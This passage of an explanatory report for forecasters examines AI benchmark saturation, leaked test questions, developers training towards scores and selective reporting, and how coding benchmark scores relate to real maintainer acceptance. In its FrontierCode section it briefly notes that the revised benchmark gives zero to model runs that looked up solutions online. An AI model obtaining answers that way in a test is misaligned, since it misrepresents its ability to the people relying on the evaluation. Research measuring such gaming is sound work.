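By September, ten models had passed 90 percent in Vals AI's tests, all using the same simple software. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0 percent, at $1.29 per task. The cheapest of the ten, GLM 5.3 Flash, scored 92.0 percent at about two cents per task.

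Vals AI also breaks the scores down by how long each task would take a person. Between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, success on the 42 tasks of one to four hours rose from 50 to 90 percent. Success on the 261 tasks of 15 minutes to an hour rose less, from 81 to 97 percent, but there are so many of them that they account for about eight of the 14 points between the two models. Only three tasks would take a person more than four hours, so a score of 97 percent is weak evidence of how well a model does on tasks that long.

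### The missing APPS results

No leading laboratory appears to have published an interview-level APPS score for any model in the table that passed 90 percent on another benchmark. Most of the available results come from academic papers, which used older models and different scoring methods.

The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) collects many of them. The highest interview-level score it lists is 55.0 percent, for GPT-4 with CodeChain, a method in which the model revises its programs by reusing parts of earlier attempts. The next highest is 28.1 percent, for GPT-3.5 with the same method.

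Even the 55.0 percent probably doesn't cover the whole interview level. GPT-4's scores on the three levels were 71.1, 55.0 and 23.3 percent, and the survey gives 61.5 percent overall. But 60 percent of the problems in the test half of APPS are interview problems, and 20 percent belong to each of the other levels. With those weights, the overall score would be:

0.2 × 71.1 + 0.6 × 55.0 + 0.2 × 23.3 = 51.9 percent

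The higher figure suggests a sample with far more introductory problems. A sample of 14 introductory, three interview and three competition problems would give almost exactly 61.5. If that was the sample, the best interview-level score in the survey is based on three problems.

Wizwand, a website that gathers benchmark records, lists a pass@1 of 91.2 percent for APPS, but the entry doesn't specify the difficulty level or whether it covers all the problems. The site's record for the interview level is 2.64 percent, which matches the score that Codex got in 2021 with filtering. Neither number could reasonably be used to settle a forecast.

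Recent papers often change the test as well. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses a fixed set of 500 APPS problems and reports the average share of test cases passed, not strict accuracy.

Laboratories had little reason to keep reporting APPS. OpenAI published HumanEval two months after APPS came out, and Codesota's *SWE-bench* describes how attention moved to HumanEval and later to LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. HumanEval was much smaller, so it was easier to run. Once competitors report a benchmark, a developer gains more from reporting it too than from reporting an older one, because readers can compare the scores. Codesota now labels APPS "saturated", although no published score on its interview-level problems is nearly high enough to support that label.

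The score would be cheap to produce. Claude Fable 5.1 used about 5,800 tokens per problem on LiveCodeBench, at a price of $50 per million output tokens. If APPS problems took the same amount, all 3,000 interview problems would cost less than $900, and the UK government's library already includes software to mark them. Still, nobody seems to have published the score so far.

A question that depends on a published score can therefore stay open long after models are good enough. Metaculus' question about introductory APPS problems was still unresolved in mid-2026. The general AI question can resolve without a published score, but if its panel has to decide, the members would need to infer the APPS result from other evidence or run the test themselves.

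### Perfect scores on olympiad problems

The most impressive indirect evidence comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. As of 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100 percent in Vals AI's *IOI*, and GPT-6.1 Sol was next with 96.89 percent.

The test has 18 problems, six from each of three years. Each model gets the problem statement, the sample cases and a compiler for C++, the contest's programming language. It can write and test programs as often as it likes, but it has no internet access and gets no score until it has finished. Vals AI then runs the final program on the official test data. Problems have parts that earn partial credit, so a model scores 100 percent only if it solves every part of all 18.

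Memorised solutions probably don't explain the result, at least for Gemini 4 Argon, which also scored 100 percent on the 2026 problems. The contest released those problems after the tested models had finished training, and they were the hardest of the three sets for many models.

Olympiad problems are much harder than a typical job interview question, so a model that solves all of them should be able to solve most of the APPS interview problems. There are still several reasons why its APPS score might be below 90 percent:

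- **Different conditions.** On the olympiad problems, the models could revise their programs after running them. The usual APPS test has the model write one Python program without running anything.
- **Few problems.** If the 18 problems were a random sample from a larger pool, a model that could solve only 85 percent of the pool would still get all 18 right about one time in 20.
- **Cleaner tests.** Contest organisers check their test data carefully, and thousands of people have seen it. The APPS problems came from several websites, and some of their tests are faulty. If a problem allows several correct outputs and the benchmark stores only one, a valid program can fail.

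The first two reasons concern how much the models could do under APPS conditions, which is probably enough for 90 percent. The last reason is the most serious because no audit has established how many interview-level problems have faulty tests. If more than about one in ten do, even a model that programmed perfectly would score below 90 percent unless it could guess the outputs those tests expect.

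### LiveCodeBench at 90.52 percent

LiveCodeBench contains the same kind of problem as APPS and has far more recent results. Its creators collect new problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, websites where programmers practise and compete. The set has therefore grown since 2024, and early scores are not comparable with recent ones. The newest version has over 1,000 problems at three levels of difficulty.

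On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was the only one of 143 entries in Vals AI's tests to score above 90 percent. Its score of 90.52 percent was about five problems above that threshold, and sampling error gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 88.7 to 92.3 percent. A forecasting question based only on whether Vals AI had reported 90 percent would resolve "yes", but the score is weak evidence that the model could solve 90 percent of similar problems.

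Thirty-one other entries scored within five points of the leader, 14 of them between 87.06 and 88.48 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in third place with 89.48 percent, cost $3.75 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.1. Models solved nearly all the easy problems and most of the medium ones, so the differences in score came mainly from the hard ones.

Vals AI then retired LiveCodeBench because it was saturated, as it did with SWE-bench Verified. It has no LiveCodeBench scores for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the two models with perfect olympiad scores, and a forecast of when a model would reach 95 percent on Vals AI's LiveCodeBench could not be resolved.

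LiveCodeBench results were sometimes a poor guide to which models were the best programmers. GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling Small both scored 85.93 percent on LiveCodeBench, but on the olympiad problems Terra scored 87.61 percent and Inkling Small scored 9.33 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 52nd on LiveCodeBench but fifth on the olympiad problems, ahead of Fable 5.1. This may be partly because the olympiad test rewards models that are good at working alone for a long time, whereas LiveCodeBench requires a single program.

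*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis also replaced older tests in its combined index with harder ones. The new tests include CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished physics problems on which the best model at the time, GPT-5.2, scored 11.6 percent.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks, most of which appear often in developers' reports. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark that might be related to saturation, including age, number of test items, citations, language, answer format, how the questions were created and whether the test data were public. The 60 include MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, but not APPS.

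Their saturation index compares the best model on a benchmark with the fifth best. If the two scores are s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, and the benchmark has n items, then:

standard error of the gap = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. An index of 0.9 or more is "very high".

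For example, the five best models on a set of 500 mathematics problems scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so the one-point gap is 0.3 standard errors and the index is 0.92.

The ordinary formula for the standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of n so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. They therefore treat a test with 500 questions as if it had about 22. With the full 500, the standard error in the example would be 0.7 points and the index would fall to 0.14, which they would call low.

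They tested this choice by using the full number of items instead. The order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3 percent of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

By their main measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those were in the "very high" category. The explanations they tested fared as follows:

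- **Age.** About 43 percent of the benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. The trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when they analysed all the properties together.
- **Number of items.** This was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. Some of that is built into the index, because a larger n makes the standard error smaller and so makes the same gap count for more.
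- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of a similar age. Crowdsourced ones looked worse, but they were also older.
- **Hidden test data.** Keeping the questions or answers private made no clear difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.
- **Answer format.** Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than those with free answers.

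Memorisation is not the only cause of saturation. If the best models can all solve a benchmark's problems, their scores will bunch together whether or not the models have seen those problems before. This may explain the finding on hidden data, which is surprising because models can't memorise unpublished questions.

A benchmark's age had a weak effect on whether it was saturated, and more than two-fifths of the newest benchmarks already were. Forecasters therefore can't safely assume that a question about a new test will stay informative for the two or three years until it closes.

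### Ninety percent and saturation

A benchmark can become saturated before or after a model first scores 90 percent on it. The table shows the formula's results for scores from several dates. The values for LiveBench (a regularly updated test of several skills) and Humanity's Last Exam are from Akhtar and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Best score (percent) | Gap to fifth place (points) | Saturation index |
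|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, May 2026 | 93.9 | 13.1 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified, September 2026 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench, September 2026 | 90.5 | 1.9 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond, 2025 | 87.7 | 4.8 | 0.88 |
| LiveBench | about 79 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | below 90 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The top models' scores on SWE-bench Verified moved much closer together in about four months. When Mythos Preview set its record, it led the next model in AI Tech Connect's ranking by more than five points, so the benchmark still separated the best models well. By September, five models were within 1.6 points of each other. The two rankings used different test setups, which may account for some of the change, but the spread among top models fell from 13.1 points to 1.6, which is too large a drop to come from setup alone.

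In the study, the top five models scored between 82.9 and 87.7 percent on GPQA Diamond. The test has only 198 questions, so its saturation index was already high before Gemini 3 Pro passed 90 percent. LiveBench was even more saturated, with scores of about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that models had stalled on LiveBench without mastering it. A new training method could spread their scores out again.

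A forecast date for 90 percent doesn't show how long a benchmark will remain useful. A forecasting question about saturation would need a different rule, such as one based on the gap between the best and fifth-best models, and might well resolve at a different time.

### Whether the wait is getting shorter

Kaliaperumal writes that benchmarks are becoming obsolete faster. He estimates that GLUE was useful for distinguishing the leading models for about two years and MMLU for about four, and that SWE-bench Verified was on track to last two. These estimates don't show a steady decline, since the oldest benchmark and the newest have about the same lifespan.

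Progress appears to accelerate more when measured by the time from release to the first score of 90 percent. The last column shows the average yearly growth in the odds of a correct answer, from the first score to the one that passed 90 percent.

| Benchmark | Released | Months to 90 percent | Yearly growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 39 | 2.1 times |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 34 | 3.0 times |
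| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 24 | 4.2 times |
| LiveCodeBench | March 2024 | 25 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 20 | 7.8 times |

Much of the decline in months arises because the table includes only benchmarks on which models have already reached 90 percent. SWE-bench Verified was 28 months old in December 2026, so if models had taken 39 months to reach 90 percent on it, as they did on MMLU, it would not be in the table yet. Humanity's Last Exam is missing because models have not reached 90 percent on it. APPS is missing for the same reason, having gone more than five and a half years without a published score of 90 percent at interview level. Adding these two benchmarks would make the pattern much less regular.

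The release dates are also debatable. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, which came out in October 2023, and counting from then makes its wait 30 months instead of 20. Codesota dates LiveCodeBench to September 2023, six months before its paper, which would make its wait 31 months. With those dates, and with o1 as the first model to pass 90 percent on MMLU, the waits in order of release are 51, 34, 31, 30 and 24 months. GPQA Diamond then has the shortest wait, and the waits for the three code benchmarks are within four months of each other.

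The growth in the odds is better evidence because it allows for different starting scores. It was also faster on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that no one could have picked for being quick. The best score there rose from about 9 percent in January 2025 to 55.5 percent in August 2026, so the odds grew by a factor of about five a year, more than twice the rate on MMLU. This comparison is not entirely fair either, because the exam's creators kept only questions that leading models had failed, which lowered the first score.

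Progress has probably sped up, as Epoch AI also found with its index of many benchmarks. But a benchmark's starting score and the difficulty of its hardest items are better guides to how long it will take to reach 90 percent than the time the last benchmark took. A forecaster who expects the next one to take less than 20 months because the last one took 20 is relying mostly on tests that happened to reach 90 percent quickly.

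## Leaked questions and training towards the test

A model's benchmark score can rise more than its ability does. One cause is contamination, where the benchmark's questions or answers appear in the model's training data. Another is training towards the test, where developers choose data and methods to raise a particular score. This can happen even if no test question enters the training data.

Contamination is hard to avoid because language models learn from huge collections of web text. Many of the questions in MMLU and APPS were online before the benchmarks existed.

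### What a leaked question is worth

Finding test questions in a model's training data doesn't prove that they changed its score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimates that about 21 percent of DROP, a reading test, was in GPT-4's training data. But the model scored 82.8 on the questions not found in that data, compared with 82.5 on the whole sample.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by leaking answers on purpose. Each of its 2,048 small programming tasks had four options, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the other half, then compared how the two versions did on the same task.

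The models scored about 25 percent, the level of guessing, without the relevant fact and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher with it. Rewording the tasks left almost all of the gain, and changing their structure left 2.8 to 5.6 points, so paraphrasing a leaked question doesn't remove the effect of the leak.

Singh applied the extra training at less than half strength and tested only two openly available models on artificial tasks, so the numbers can't be used as a correction for other models. The weaker training may also explain why the gains look small, given that each fact appeared 64 times in the training data.

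Leaks during a model's main training can matter much more. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed an experiment called Hubble, in which researchers inserted test documents into a model's training data a known number of times. One copy raised the score by about 1 point compared with a model trained without the documents, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40.

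A leak adds less when the score is already high, because the model would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a share L, and that the memorised questions are of average difficulty. Then:

score = a + (1 − a) × L

OpenAI estimated that about 0.6 percent of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data. Even if the model had memorised all of those answers, they would account for less than 0.1 points of its 86.4 percent score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a figure of over 16 percent for Meta's Llama 2. The same calculation gives up to 6 points of that model's score of about 69 percent, but the two companies may have counted overlaps differently.

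### New questions of the same kind

The most direct test for contamination is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, GSM1k. Human writers produced its 1,205 problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in number of steps and size of answers.

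The new problems closely matched the old ones in style and difficulty. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected by chance. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, but the leading models showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. They pointed out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seemed unlikely that the company had kept the test out of only that model's training data.

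Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-CF*, an alternative to MMLU, from new questions collected from more than a thousand websites. They reworded the questions, shuffled the answer options and sometimes replaced one option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 88.0 percent on MMLU but only 73.4 percent on the new set. Much of this drop is unrelated to leaks, because the researchers deliberately chose harder questions.

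The differences between models are more informative. Among 20 of the models tested, the drop in score ranged from 11.3 to 18.6 points. If the harder questions lowered every model's score by about the same amount, leaks could explain up to about seven points of the difference between models. A leak that helped all the models equally wouldn't affect these differences.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.3 points higher than Llama 3 70B on MMLU but 0.1 points lower on the new set. Training towards MMLU could explain the difference, and so could a different prompt for one of the MMLU scores.

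Zhao and colleagues published half of their 20,000 questions and kept the other half private. GPT-4o scored 73.4 percent on both halves. If later models do better on the public half than on the private half, the public questions have probably leaked into their training data.

### Problems with dates

LiveCodeBench limits leaks by recording when each programming problem appeared in a contest. Testers can then score a model using only problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data end.

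The dates also allow a check for contamination, since a model that has memorised solutions should do worse on problems from after its cutoff. But later contests tend to be harder, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. Zhang and Stadie therefore compared each model with newer ones whose cutoffs came after all the problems in the study. For example, if an older model's score falls by 15 points after its cutoff and the newer models' scores fall by 6 points between the same two periods, the extra 9 points are a sign of leakage.

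They used up to 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, and looked at the 160 days on either side of each model's cutoff:

| Model | Training cutoff | Extra drop after the cutoff (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | July 2024 | 5.1 | Borderline |
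| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | Yes, in the wrong direction |
| Kimi K2 | December 2024 | −0.2 | No |

The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are convincing because neither model showed a significant drop at any of the other dates tested. Memorised solutions can't explain GPT-5's negative result, so the newer models were evidently not a fair comparison for it. This problem also weakens the reassuring results for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2. Even without it, their margins of error are wide enough that leaked questions could have raised their scores by about seven points.

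*InteractBench* (2026), another set of competition programming problems, tried successive dividing years and found no sudden drop in scores for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is mildly reassuring, but Zhang and Stadie prove that a flat curve can't show that a test is free of leaked questions. They also describe earlier work in which scores on questions rewritten by a model didn't decline after the cutoff, even though the tested models had been exposed to the material.

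Comparing problem dates with a model's training cutoff helps guard against leaked questions only if the benchmark keeps adding new problems. The last LiveCodeBench problem Zhang and Stadie used dates from April 2025. They list cutoffs of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, so any of those problems may have been in the models' training data. When Vals AI reported Claude Fable 5.1's score of 90.52 percent in September 2026, even the latest of those problems was more than a year old.

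### Asking for the exact words

Researchers can also show a model part of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the exact remaining text 54.6 percent of the time. It also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the unfinished problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent.

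On LiveMathBench, a newer set, the Qwen model never reproduced the missing text and got only 2 percent of the answers right. It could complete 20 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest but none from the 2025 edition. These differences are hard to explain unless the model had memorized the older problems.

This contamination had already misled researchers. Several studies had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when their training rewarded answers at random. When the same researchers used newly generated arithmetic problems instead, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement.

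Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, tried a similar check on closed models. They hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and had the model guess it. Nobody can normally deduce the exact wording of a wrong answer, so a correct guess suggests that the model memorized the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed correctly much more often on older benchmarks, including the machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro, than on newly generated questions.

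Some options are easy to guess because they follow a pattern, such as 10, 20, 30 and 40, so this check can raise false alarms. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse at guessing the missing options in the new questions, even though it had written those questions itself, which should have made guessing easier.

### Training towards a score

Leaked questions don't explain every inflated score. Zhang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between how far a model's score fell on GSM1k and how readily it generated the text of GSM8k. One of the models with the largest drops was not especially likely to generate that text. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded solution steps, and this training may have passed on information about the right solutions. The Llemma models' training data did contain a few GSM8k problems, but their scores hardly fell on the new problems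 in GSM1k.

Developers can raise a score without leaked questions by collecting training data that resemble the test, or by saving many versions of a model during training and releasing the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured the effect of similar data using Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by users' votes. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but helped little on other tasks.

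Some of the gain from this kind of training is real ability, since a model that has practised on thousands of contest problems is better at solving them. But its score should not be treated as a measure of programming ability in general. Epoch AI thinks companies work hard to raise their scores on SWE-bench Verified. If they do, that is a good reason to forecast a higher score, but a weaker reason to expect better software engineering.

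### Private tests and chosen results

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies do this without publishing every score.

A company can benefit from submitting even identical copies of a model. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, but a company that can choose among noisy results will tend to publish a lucky one. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, so they have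 an interest in the outcome.

Reporting only the best score from several versions of a model can overstate its accuracy. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each with an expected score of 88 percent and a random spread (standard deviation) of 1.5 points. The best of the ten will score about 90.3 percent on average, although none has an expected score of 90 percent.

### Rules against leaked results

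Some forecasting questions have rules meant to exclude inflated scores. Metaculus' questions about the best MMLU score exclude models "specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset". Because of the word "specifically", a model probably still qualifies if the large collection of web text it was trained on happened to include the questions.

Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 bet on short timelines had a stricter rule, which excluded results if "some of the test examples were included in the training set". Read literally, this would rule out GPT-4's MMLU score, because about 84 of the test's questions, or 0.6 percent, were in the training data. It would also penalise companies for reporting leaks, since a company that never checked for them, or never published what it found, would not be disqualified.

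Outsiders can rarely check either rule for a closed model. *Test of Time* (2025) notes that most leading developers don't publish their training data. Tests of the model itself can sometimes detect contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) tried a detector on benchmarks with a new edition each year. Across six models, the typical contamination score was 5 to 15 points lower for editions released after the model's cutoff.

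But developers can train a model on test questions in ways that are hard to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions raised their scores sharply, yet almost all detection methods did little better than guessing. These methods can therefore show that a model has seen a test but can't rule it out, so in practice the eligibility rules depend on developers to report truthfully what they trained on.

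To guard against leaks, a question writer could instead require a score on problems published after the model's training cutoff, or on a private test run by an outsider. However, the study of 60 benchmarks found no clear benefit from hidden test data. Either way, someone has to pay for new test questions until the forecast closes.

### Whether a few points matter

A common reply is that contamination usually adds only a few points and that models rank in much the same order on new questions. The evidence supports the claim about rankings. For the 20 models in Zhao and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between MMLU and the new questions is 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. There are exceptions, such as Qwen2-72B, which fell from eighth to 15th.

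The claim about "a few points" holds for the leading models on GSM1k, and probably for GPT-4 on MMLU. It doesn't hold for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, where the extra drop was about nine points even though both were leading models, or for the Qwen model that could recite more than half of MATH-500.

Rankings also matter less to a forecaster than to someone choosing a model. If every score is five points too high, the ranking is unaffected, but the forecast date for reaching 90 percent is too early. The table shows how much later a model would reach 90 percent without the inflation. It uses the growth rates from earlier sections, where the odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year on MMLU and 5.8 a year on SWE-bench Verified.

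| Inflation at a reported 90 percent (points) | Delay at MMLU's rate (months) | Delay at SWE-bench Verified's rate (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

A three-point inflation in scores therefore matters little when progress is fast, but can move the date by about five months when progress is slow. This calculation assumes that the reported growth rate is accurate. If leaks increase as a benchmark gets older, the reported trend will be too steep, and the real delay will be longer.

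### Two forecasts instead of one

A forecaster should predict the reported score and the underlying ability separately. For example, someone might expect a model to score 92 percent on the public version of a coding benchmark by next June, but only 86 percent on new problems of the same difficulty.

The reported score settles most forecasting questions, so a forecast should account for everything that can raise that score, such as leaked questions, training towards the test and a company's choice among several results. Expecting the score to be inflated is a reason to lower the forecast only if the question's rules exclude inflated scores and someone can enforce them.

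A forecast of ability should start from results on new questions where they exist. Where they don't, the forecaster can subtract an estimate of the inflation from the public score, but should give a wide range rather than a single figure. For an old public set and a closed model, that range could be zero to ten points. Zhang and Stadie warn that the drop in scores around a model's training cutoff can't be used to correct the score for the whole benchmark.

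## What high scores say about real work

A score of 90 percent measures only how well a model does on the benchmark's items, even if no questions leaked and the answer key is perfect. An employer wants to know whether the model can do a job. Jobs involve longer tasks, in which errors can compound, and instructions that leave a lot unsaid. Usually a person has to judge whether the work is good enough without an answer key.

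A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A score of 90 percent on MMLU's professional law questions shows that a model can usually pick the best of four answers after somebody else has gathered the facts and framed the question. Lawyers spend much of their time gathering facts and framing questions, which MMLU doesn't test. Similarly, each APPS problem specifies its input and output exactly and requires a short new program, but much professional programming consists of changing large existing programs.

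Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmark creators deal with this. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 (percent) |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2 |
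| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compared models with people | 32.4 |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10 |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review shows that creators rarely checked whether their benchmarks were valid, but a benchmark may be valid even if its creators gave no evidence of it.

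Benchmark questions taken from convenient sources can subtly mislead. Contests that ban calculators, for example, use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on those problems therefore doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified looks more like real work than MMLU or APPS because its tasks are real bugs that developers fixed. But software grades the solutions. In a real project, a developer submits a change as a "pull request", and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) either merges it into the main code or asks for changes.

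METR (2026) compared the two standards. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 tasks. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

Maintainers also disagree about what counts as good code, so METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these fixes. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34 percent into 50 percent.

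After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 points below the test score, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that the models averaged about 58 percent on the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23 percent of their attempts, or 33 percent after adjustment. Maintainers rejected some attempts over style. In others, they found that the change didn't fix the bug or broke something else, although it had passed the tests.

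The models were at an important disadvantage because they got a single attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the models' job easier.

METR also counted every change that failed the benchmark's tests as one a maintainer would reject. OpenAI's audit found many tests that fail valid fixes, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. But when METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes from 27 tasks, they found a valid fix in only one task, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

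These numbers can't be reliably extended to a score of 90 percent, because the best model in the study passed the tests on only 66 percent of the tasks and newer models may write cleaner code. If the gap stayed at 24 points, the adjusted merge rate would be 66 percent, and if the ratio stayed the same, it would be about 52 percent. METR found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it kept only the models that had led the field, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

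### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would require before merging a change.

Some requirements are "blockers", and a change that fails any of them scores zero. A change that passes them all is scored on the weighted share of all requirements it meets, including optional ones such as readability. If a model passes the blockers on half the tasks and earns 80 percent of the points on those, its score is 40 percent. A score of 90 percent would therefore mean at least 90 percent of the model's changes were good enough to merge.

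The grading is designed to avoid the faults of older benchmarks. A language model adapts the tests to the solution's function names, so a valid fix shouldn't fail because of a name. The model's own tests must also fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.

In one task, the model has to send every warning message in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. The maintainer had made this flaw grounds for rejecting the code, because a later change to the function might affect only the first line. Other maintainers might have accepted it, since METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted.

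In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4 percent. It scored 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest and 51.8 percent on all 150. Each larger set includes the smaller ones, so these scores work out to about 55 percent on the middle 50 tasks and 87 percent on the easiest 50. The 13.4 percent figure therefore depends heavily on which tasks Cognition put in the hardest set.

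No later score is directly comparable with it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version reports only the 100-task and 150-task sets, and gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online. On the 100 tasks, the best score rose from 34.3 percent in June to 54.6 percent in October, although part of the change may come from the revision. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced harder tasks on 27 October.

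| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The new version has 43 percent more blockers, and its model solutions change 67 percent more files. It puts more weight on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a related part, the model should fix both.

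GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 100 percent on Vals AI's olympiad problems, but on Cognition's benchmark they are 16 points apart and both score below 50. Solving a hard, fully specified problem and making an acceptable change to somebody else's program are evidently different skills. Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, and outsiders can't check them because the tasks are private. However, the new version doesn't favor Cognition's own model, which dropped from third to sixth of the eight models listed.

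### Output at work

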